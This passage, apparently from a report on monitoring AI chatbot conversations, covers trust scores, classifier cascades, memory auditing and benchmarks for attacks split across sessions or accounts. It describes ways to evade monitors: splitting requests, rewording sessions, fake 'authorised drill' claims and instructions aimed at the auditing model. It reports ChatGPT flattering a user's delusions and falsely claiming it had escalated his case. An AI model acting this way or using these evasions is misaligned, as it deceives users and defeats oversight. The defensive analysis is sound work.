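A check that reads the whole conversation will find the same evidence again at the next turn. After an alarm, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and Anthropic warns users that switching back may trigger another alarm because the original request is still in the history. Editing that request often helps avoid another alarm, but it would also help an attacker, so an operator has to keep the unedited version in the session record.

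Developers who use Claude in their own programs can use "sticky routing", which is described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. For about an hour after a switch, it sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. This avoids paying for an attempt that the first model would probably refuse again. But a user wrongly flagged at turn four may still be talking to the weaker model at turn ten, after the subject has changed.

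The fallback also needs enough capacity, because the user gets the original refusal if the second model is overloaded. The same would happen at the insurer if the audit sent 300 callers a day to a desk that can handle 50.

THRD, the four-module defence, never returns to normal after a refusal, while OpenAI's 2025 router could return at the next message. The insurer's software would do better to return to normal when a caller proves they are entitled than after a set time, because the first caller can easily wait an hour or send ten polite messages but can't easily pass a sound identity check. Once the identity system confirms the spouse's identity and the policy database lists them as entitled, the software can mark the alarm about the claim as resolved and record the reason. Auditors can then see both the alarm and how it was resolved.

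### A trust level that rises and falls

*CivicShield*, which proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots, lets users regain trust through good behaviour. Each user has a trust level between 0 and 4, which rises after a clean turn and falls after a suspicious one. The chatbot may disclose information only if the user's trust level is high enough for that information.

The trust level, together with the risk score, the type of question and signs of unusual behaviour, determines how closely people supervise the session. There are five tiers:

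1. The chatbot answers routine questions alone.
2. It answers alone, and employees review the logs later.
3. A supervisor watches almost live and can step in.
4. A person approves each critical reply before the user sees it.
5. A person takes over, with the full conversation in front of them.

A session cut-off works alongside the tiers. After a set number of violations, the chatbot gives only safe responses or ends the session. *CivicShield* leaves that number to the operator.

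Suppose trust rises by a after a clean turn and falls by b after a flagged one, and the detector wrongly flags a share p of a harmless user's turns. Away from the upper and lower limits, the average change per turn is

(1 − p) × a − p × b.

This is above zero when a is greater than p × (a + b), which means

p < a ÷ (a + b).

If a clean turn adds 1 point (a) and an alarm subtracts 9 (b), the limit is 10 per cent. A user whose turns trigger false alarms 5 per cent of the time gains 0.5 points per turn on average, while one at 12 per cent loses 0.2. It takes nine clean turns to regain the points lost to one false alarm, which is longer than the insurer's whole session. The simulated version of CivicShield adds 0.5 and subtracts 2, so its limit is 20 per cent and it takes four clean turns to regain the loss.

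The condition must hold for each user separately. A detector might wrongly flag 2 per cent of all harmless turns but one in eight of a pharmacist's, and with a loss of 9 the pharmacist's trust would fall towards zero. The limit is also lower if the detector gives the false alarm a high severity rating, because the framework multiplies the loss by a severity factor. Doubling the loss from 9 to 18 lowers the limit to 5.3 per cent. The published proof omits the severity factor from the calculation for harmless users.

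### Do slow attackers face a dilemma?

*CivicShield* argues that concentrating an attack in a few turns makes trust collapse, while spreading it out requires many clean-looking turns to build trust slowly. From this it derives a maximum attack length. In the simulated settings, the maximum is about 13 turns for a detector that misses 30 per cent of hostile turns and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones.

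The argument fails for gradual escalation because attackers, like harmless users, gain trust on average if the detector flags fewer than 20 per cent of their turns. An attacker flagged on one turn in ten gains 0.25 points per turn. The insurer's first caller, whose early requests all look routine, would reach turn four with 1.5 points more trust than at the start. The formula is consistent with this, since its maximum grows without limit as the share of missed turns approaches 75 per cent.

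The proof also wrongly treats the minimum time an attacker needs to build trust as a maximum. Nothing in the trust rule prevents an attacker from chatting harmlessly for another hundred turns. The rule does limit the attacker's pace. Under the simulated settings, an attacker can have one flagged turn for every four clean ones and continue until the session cut-off or the risk score stops them. The framework's author acknowledges that an attacker who adapts during the session may get around part of the bound.

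According to another theorem, trust levels will separate attackers from harmless users within about 20 turns, with 95 per cent confidence. But the proof requires a maximum trust level of at least 43, and the framework's maximum is 4.

The tests are separate from these theorems and covered only four of the seven layers, including the trust level and the risk score but none of the human tiers. The simulated system blocked all 70 gradual attacks, on average at turn 5 of 12 for the faster kind and turn 12 of 21 for the slower kind. But the framework's author wrote those attacks, and the slower ones typically triggered the alarm when enough security vocabulary appeared. On an outside collection of single harmful requests, the system detected all ten about malware and hacking but only four of ten about fraud and deception, and fraud is the insurer's problem.

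The headline false alarm rate of 2.9 per cent is also misleading for conversations. Of the 720 harmless items in the test set, 570 were single messages, and the system blocked none of them. It blocked 14 per cent of the other 150, which were conversations. One detector had learned what normal looks like from those same 150 conversations, so the rate on new ones could be higher.

### Flags that nobody acts on

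A good response plan is useless if alarms don't trigger it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed a ChatGPT conversation of more than a million words. The user, a Canadian businessman called Allan Brooks, came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs for about three weeks.

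Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Nolan (2025) that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

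These flags came from Adler's later analysis. OpenAI hadn't said whether it ran the classifiers on live conversations, so the case doesn't prove that the company ignored live alarms. The percentages would also be easier to interpret alongside figures for ordinary chats, because that version of ChatGPT was known for agreeing with users too readily.

It is clearer what happened after Brooks raised the alarm himself. He told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it replied that it was escalating the matter for review. Later it told him that the session had several critical flags and was awaiting human review as a serious incident. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither start a human review nor see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to the support team, describing severe psychological harm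 and offering the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and further messages brought more generic advice.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress and begun to encourage breaks in long sessions.

An operator can avoid the same failures by deciding in advance who receives each type of alarm, how soon they must respond, and what the software does if they don't. If nobody at the insurer reviews a held payout change within a day, the hold should stay in place and the customer should get a message with a phone number. The chatbot should tell a customer that it has passed a case to an employee only after the software confirms the transfer.

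### The cost of rereading

A session audit that reads the whole conversation at every turn reads the first turn again and again. Suppose a session has 40 turns of 300 tokens each. The audit reads 300 tokens at turn one, 600 at turn two and 12,000 at turn forty. The total is

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 300 × 820 = 246,000 tokens.

Isolated checks would read each turn once, or 12,000 tokens in all. Doubling the session to 80 turns would double that total, but it would roughly quadruple the total for rereading the whole session at every turn, to 972,000 tokens. Checking only the latest five turns each time would take 57,000 tokens for the 40-turn session.

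Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading. As a model reads text, it produces intermediate results for each token. If the server keeps them, the model can process the 300 new tokens in each turn without recomputing the rest. Over 40 turns, it would process 12,000 tokens afresh and reuse stored results for the other 234,000. Assuming for illustration that reusing a token's results takes a tenth as much computation as processing the token, the total is equivalent to processing 35,400 tokens afresh.

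The saving depends on the earlier text staying exactly the same. If the operator replaces the early turns with a summary, the model has to process the new version from the beginning. A different model can't use the stored results either, so switching models after an alarm would mean paying to store the conversation again. Anthropic gives developers a credit to offset this for most such switches.

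### A cheap check before a costly one

The operator can also run a check that uses little compute on everything, and one that uses more compute only on what the first check flags. This arrangement is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, traces it to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first step that used little compute quickly rejected most of the picture. If the model running the second check reads the history at 5.5 per cent of turns, spread evenly through the 40-turn session, it reads about 13,500 tokens instead of 246,000.

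The 5.5 per cent comes from Anthropic's newer classifiers. Their first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations Claude already computes while writing its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score gives the probe 55 per cent of the weight and the classifier 45 per cent.

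The table shows how cost and performance changed over four versions. A serious gap here means one that let an attack get detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious gaps per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
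| One classifier that reads replies in context | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the third version, the small classifier used about 77 per cent of the compute because it read everything, while the larger one read only about a tenth. Replacing the small classifier with a probe therefore removed most of the remaining compute. The final version uses about a fortieth as much compute as the second version.

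The paper's main comparison sets a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent against the 0.38 per cent published for the original system. The table shows a smaller improvement, because the first version refused only 0.073 per cent of queries, and the final version refused slightly more than the second and third. The last figure for gaps is based on a single gap in 198,000 attempts. A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent per query is very low, but it could still affect about 2 per cent of 40-turn sessions if the errors were independent.

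A probe has an advantage in session audits because Claude has already processed the conversation in order to answer, so its activations can carry information from earlier turns without extra processing. A low-compute check that reads only the newest message would find nothing suspicious in the first caller's requests, so they would never reach the check that uses more compute.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) shows how many attacks a weak first check can miss, though it covers attacks on websites rather than chats. A strong model that read all the traffic flagged 99 per cent of one unfamiliar type of attack. When a simple text-matching model read the traffic first and passed the most suspicious fifth to the strong model, the pair flagged 19 per cent. With a better first model, the pair flagged 79 per cent.

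Google's version passes about 8 per cent of traffic to a larger model and does better than that model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, according to an overview in *Exstill* (2026). The hardest part was getting the probe to work on long inputs as well as short ones, which a session audit also requires. The overview also reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its slow, reasoning-based check separately from the reply, so the user doesn't have to wait, but the result may come too late to stop that reply.

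Adding checks has diminishing returns. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a very small guard model that screened prompts reduced attack success by 54 per cent and usefulness by 0.8 per cent. Four guard models together reduced attack success by 95.4 per cent and usefulness by 11.5 per cent. *CivicShield* estimates that its layers would roughly double the computing cost per query if only one query in ten needs several models to agree. That estimate leaves out the cost of the employees who would handle the 1 to 3 per cent of queries that reach a person.

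### Keeping a record of suspicion

The system records every alarm, and most of these records will be about people who did nothing wrong. Labeling the bereaved spouse a suspected fraudster in the record could affect how the insurer handles the claim, while listing only published rules and refused lookups reveals little.

How long an operator needs to keep a record depends on what the record is for. For sticky routing, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation and the name of the model that answered. It keeps these for about an hour and doesn't store the messages for this purpose. That is enough to route the next request, but an employee couldn't use it to review a disputed alarm. OpenAI's "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, contain much more information. OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.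 In its tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about very sensitive matters.

People may also read the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access and binds them to confidentiality. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find a violation, which can lead to a ban on all of the user's accounts. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, means and time. Reviewers may correct a classifier's mistake, but to do so they have to read a private conversation that shouldn't have been flagged.

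Users can appeal bans and other enforcement decisions, but milder measures are harder to challenge. OpenAI states that a notice about additional checks doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. Even so, after a run of suspicious biology or cybersecurity requests, the checks can slow every request the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. Clicking the thumbs-down button doesn't lift them. The checks end once recent activity no longer meets the criteria, but new risky-looking requests extend them, so a security researcher doing ordinary work could face them for a long time.

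Researchers can ask Anthropic for special access, which means giving the company more information about themselves. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and mentions "account trust signals" that help reduce false alarms. According to the same page, files, search results and stored memories can trigger a check, so users may come under suspicion for text they didn't write. They may also have to pay for a false alarm, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, including those it blocks over biology. Anthropic says false alarms are least common in the categories it charges for.

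Public bodies have conflicting legal duties. *CivicShield* notes that monitoring users' behaviour may create a "system of records" under the US Privacy Act, which can require a public notice. Agencies must also assess the effect on privacy, and *CivicShield* advises them to store attack patterns instead of raw conversations. But chat logs and safety decisions are also federal records, which agencies have to keep for set periods and may have to release on request. *CivicShield* also warns that people with cognitive disabilities and non-native speakers may trigger its behaviour detector more often, so they would be over-represented in those records.

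The insurer can limit the damage by recording "claim lookup refused, no registered entitlement" instead of "suspected fraud". Once the spouse's paperwork arrives, an employee can check that entry against the policy database and mark it resolved. The spouse should be able to see and dispute the entry, and the employee who decides the claim doesn't need to see it.

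## Escalation spread over several sessions or accounts

Ending a session does little to stop a user who can open another. If each session's audit starts without a record of earlier sessions, a user can also evade the audit by making each request in a separate session. According to *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report from Cisco's Talos security researchers, criminals have split risky work across sessions and files to get past AI models' safeguards.

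Suppose the insurer's first caller spreads the five requests over five days. Each session contains one request that many customers make, so the insurer cannot distinguish the caller from those customers by scoring each session alone. Lowering the threshold flags more of both. Halting 1 per cent of such sessions at random would interrupt the caller's plan about 5 per cent of the time. To interrupt it 90 per cent of the time, the insurer would have to halt 37 per cent of the harmless sessions. If the caller could retry each request once, even that rate would interrupt the plan only about half the time.

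A permission check at the claim lookup works equally well when requests are spread over several days, because it uses the insurer's database, not the conversation. The gap between sessions matters when forged papers have already passed that check, or when no database lists who is allowed to have the answer.

### CSTM-Bench

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces CSTM-Bench, a test collection for this problem. A cross-session threat here is a set of sessions that together break the agent's policy. Each case uses one of seven short policies, for roles such as customer support or financial advice, that state what the agent may do and must never do.

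The 26 types of attack combine their pieces in four ways. In some, each session builds on the last. In others, the pieces look unrelated and do harm only together. Some attacks pass protected information through a harmless-looking step, such as a summary, to hide where it came from. The rest target the auditing model with messages that look ordinary separately but form an instruction to it once a program joins them into one log.

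A program builds each case from a handwritten plan that gives each session its part. A language model writes each session without seeing the others, and the program pads short messages with realistic text and mixes in harmless sessions. The collection has 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless cases and 14 hard harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more. Only 109 messages in about 1,100 sessions belong to an attack. Some attacks end with a claim that everything so far was an authorised drill, and an auditor that withdraws its alarm in response scores a miss.

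In a second version of the collection, another model reworded the attack sessions that looked bad on their own but kept file names, web addresses and tool names unchanged. A judge that reads one session at a time then missed 90 of 113 such sessions.

Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| What the judge reads | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary cases (of 14) | False alarms, hard cases (of 14) |
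|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row means that every original attack contained at least one session that looked bad by itself, so those cases didn't require an audit across sessions. After the rewording, 12 attacks had no such session. The judge that read the full log caught five of them, but it missed six attacks that the single-session judge still caught.

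More history therefore helped with some attacks and hurt with others. The longest log filled less than 15 per cent of the model's one-million-token limit, so the judge always had enough space. Azarafrooz attributes the worse results to dilution by the harmless messages. The rewording probably contributed too, because it presented the sessions as authorised work and the judge accepted that description. The experiment didn't lengthen one case step by step, so it can't show at what length more history starts to hurt. An auditor that kept every case in a single log would have passed the one-million-token limit about a third of the way through the collection.

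These are small numbers from one company's models and untuned instructions, and Azarafrooz warns that the margins of error overlap. The full-log judge gave its verdict only after reading the whole case, so it may have caught attacks too late to stop them.

### Which old messages to keep

Having a model reread months of chats at every turn is too expensive for an operator. If the operator keeps only the newest messages, a user can easily push the early steps out with harmless questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. Compared with judging prompts one at a time, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with one model and from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller guard model. Both models are now old, and mixing in harmless questions still increased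 false alarms.

Selecting messages by how suspicious they look works poorly for gradual escalation, because the early steps look the least suspicious. If one ordinary question in ten looks worse than "Which documents count as proof?", then after about 300 ordinary questions, 30 worse-looking ones will have filled all 30 places and pushed that one out. The operator has to guess which messages will matter when combined with later ones.

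The selection in CSTM-Bench works by distance. A program converts each message into an embedding and compares it with examples of requests that the policy allows. It keeps the message if it lies further from the typical allowed request than 90 per cent of those examples do, and the excess distance becomes the message's weight. When the 50 places are full, the program merges the two entries with the lowest value of

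(distance between them)² ÷ (sum of their weights).

Dividing by the weights makes the program merge the most suspicious pair first when pairs are equally close. The judge then receives only the text of the heavier message, so the rule can discard half of the evidence it was meant to save.

CSTM-Bench never tested this rule for dropping messages, so how well it works is unknown. None of the benchmark's attacks had more than 40 messages, and the 50 places never filled up. The better results must come from leaving out some messages on arrival, from the order of the messages, or from the judge's instructions, which differed from those for the full log.

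The selection also saves less computation than its size suggests. On average, only 44 per cent of the ordered list stayed in place from one check to the next, which limits the benefit of caching.

The insurer's list of details released from each claim file avoids much of the problem because it is short enough to keep in full.

### Ordinary conversation can make memory unsafe

Anything an agent carries from one session to the next can also change how it behaves. Earlier tests showed that memory software can record a user's doubtful claim as fact, but memory can become unsafe even without a false claim. On a busy afternoon, a user might tell an assistant to send routine replies without asking. If the assistant stores this as "send emails without confirmation", it may send an important message next month without asking.

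Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested this on OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files. They ran 70 routine conversations of 24 turns each, plus four copies of each conversation that were altered by planting one instruction in each copy, for 350 in all. They then used fixed rules to rate each changed file from 0 to 3 on three dangers: weaker permission limits, wider use of tools, and acting without checks. A file's harm score is the average of its three ratings multiplied by a weight, which is 3 for the main memory file and 1 for minor ones. For example, a change to the main file rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 3 × 4/3 = 4. The total harm score is the sum of the scores of all the changed files.

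Routine conversations averaged between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model. Planting an instruction in the same conversation changed the average by at most about one point, and sometimes lowered it, so most of the harm came from the routine part.

However, a language model wrote these conversations around patterns such as the gradual loss of confirmation steps, so "routine" overstates how ordinary they were. In a check with 50 conversations developed from real chats, the scores were lower, but all four models still stored some risky changes.

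### StateGuard and the user's confirmation

Xu and colleagues also built StateGuard, which compares the memory files before and after each interaction. One or three language models check the added lines, and StateGuard undoes any changes they flag as risky before those changes can become defaults for later sessions. Auditing costs $0.0020 to $0.0036 per run.

Across its four versions, StateGuard missed 4 to 17 per cent of risky changes and wrongly undid 48 to 61 per cent of harmless ones. Undoing that many harmless changes makes an assistant forget about half of what it should remember, so it becomes much less useful. The best version, in which three models vote on specific criteria, missed 4 or 5 per cent of risky changes. Voting didn't reduce the false alarms, which suggests the three models tend to make the same mistakes. This version also lowered the average harm score to between 0.03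 and 0.14, but a program that rejected every change would score zero.

Xu and colleagues suggest postponing doubtful changes and asking the user to confirm them. This suits a personal assistant whose owner is honest and knows whether "without confirmation" was meant for one afternoon or permanently. A useful question would include the exact line, the conversation it came from, and what the agent would do differently.

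Too many questions could make the check ineffective. Suppose an assistant proposes ten harmless changes and one risky one each week, and the check flags 55 per cent of the harmless changes and 95 per cent of the risky ones. The user would get six or seven questions a week, and about one in seven would concern a risky change. Someone who has approved five harmless changes in a row may well approve the sixth without reading it. The experiments used simulated conversations, so they do not show how carefully people would answer.

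Asking the user for confirmation does not help if the user is the attacker, as with the approval requests in *NEXUS*. If the first caller's chat produces a stored note that "the caller may discuss both policies", the insurer should confirm it with the other policyholder rather than the caller.

### Linking by account, device, organisation or content

An operator has to decide which past sessions to link before auditing them together. Any way of linking them can miss some of an attacker's sessions and combine sessions from unrelated people.

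| Link | What it would catch | How a new identity defeats it | Shared use and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | One person returning over several days | The user opens another account | Combines the questions of relatives or colleagues who share a login |
| Device | Several accounts on one phone or computer | The user changes device or clears its stored identifier | Combines strangers on a library computer, and tracks people who haven't logged in |
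| Organisation | Staff accounts that divide a task between them | The user registers another organisation or uses a personal account | One employee's behaviour can restrict everyone, and the employer may learn what staff asked |
| Content | Related requests from accounts with no visible connection | A new name alone doesn't help, but new wording or a crowd of similar requests may | Compares everybody's conversations, and groups strangers who share an illness or a job |

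Linking chats by account requires the least new data, because the operator usually stores chats by account already. Linking them by content requires the most, and users would find it hard to discover or appeal a link to a stranger's suspicious chat.

Linking conversations by content can find attacks that other links miss. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations from all accounts as they arrive. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30 per cent earlier than one that read each conversation separately. It added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for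 any service with millions of users.

In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) link an agent's actions in a graph if the actions share a session, a file or web address, or similar content. On attacks modelled on 24 real campaigns, their detectors reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96, while a judge reading single messages did little better than chance. The graph networks beat the best ordinary classifier by only three to five points. The harmless half of the data is also weak evidence. A language model invented those activity logs, while the attack logs came from real runs in a test environment, so a detector could partly be recognising invented logs. When an attack left few traces among the harmless ones, F1 scores fell sharply, in one campaign to 0.06 even though accuracy was 95 per cent.

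### The same requests from one person or from five

Suppose five new accounts each ask a coding assistant for a different harmless piece of software. They may belong to five programmers, or to one attacker who will assemble the pieces elsewhere. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the operator sees the same requests, accounts and timing in both cases, no defence based on that information can tell them apart. A better language model doesn't help, because the operator still doesn't know who receives the answers.

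They tested this with 91 harmful programming tasks, split into harmless-looking requests, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. Defences were allowed to refuse at most 1 per cent of these harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best practical defence within those limits let 97.6 per cent of the attacks succeed. *TwinGate* (2026), one of the defences they adapted, was designed to link requests by content in traffic that can't be traced to users, but it blocked nothing at the setting chosen for it.

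Sun and colleagues also gave one defence perfect information about which piece each request supplied. When it kept a single record for all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22 to 25 per cent of the matching harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each visible identity, it refused no harmless requests and stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new identity every time.

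Stable accounts can help if attackers have only one attempt. When harmless users keep returning under accounts the operator recognises, the operator can treat new accounts more strictly. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every single-attempt attack while refusing 0.8 per cent of matching harmless requests. When harmless users also arrived under new identities, the refusal rate rose to 17.5 per cent. Even in the favourable arrangement, with refusals capped at 1 per cent, 37 per cent of attacks succeeded when attackers had two attempts and 92 per cent when they had sixteen.

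The operator can therefore gain more by making new identities harder to obtain than by reading the requests more closely. Sun and colleagues list payment, reputation, request limits, and credentials that can prove a fact about a person without revealing who they are. Each makes access harder for some people. A payment requirement excludes people without a bank card, and a reputation system treats every newcomer as suspect.

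The insurer can spot escalation across accounts more easily than the coding assistant can, because few strangers have a reason to ask about one particular claim. It can record in the claim file which details it released or refused, and to which account. Requests from five new accounts about the same claim would then appear together, and the insurer wouldn't need to compare other customers' chats. But a spouse, a solicitor and a hospital may all ask about one claim in the same week, so when requests suddenly cluster, the insurer should recheck identities before it considers refusing.
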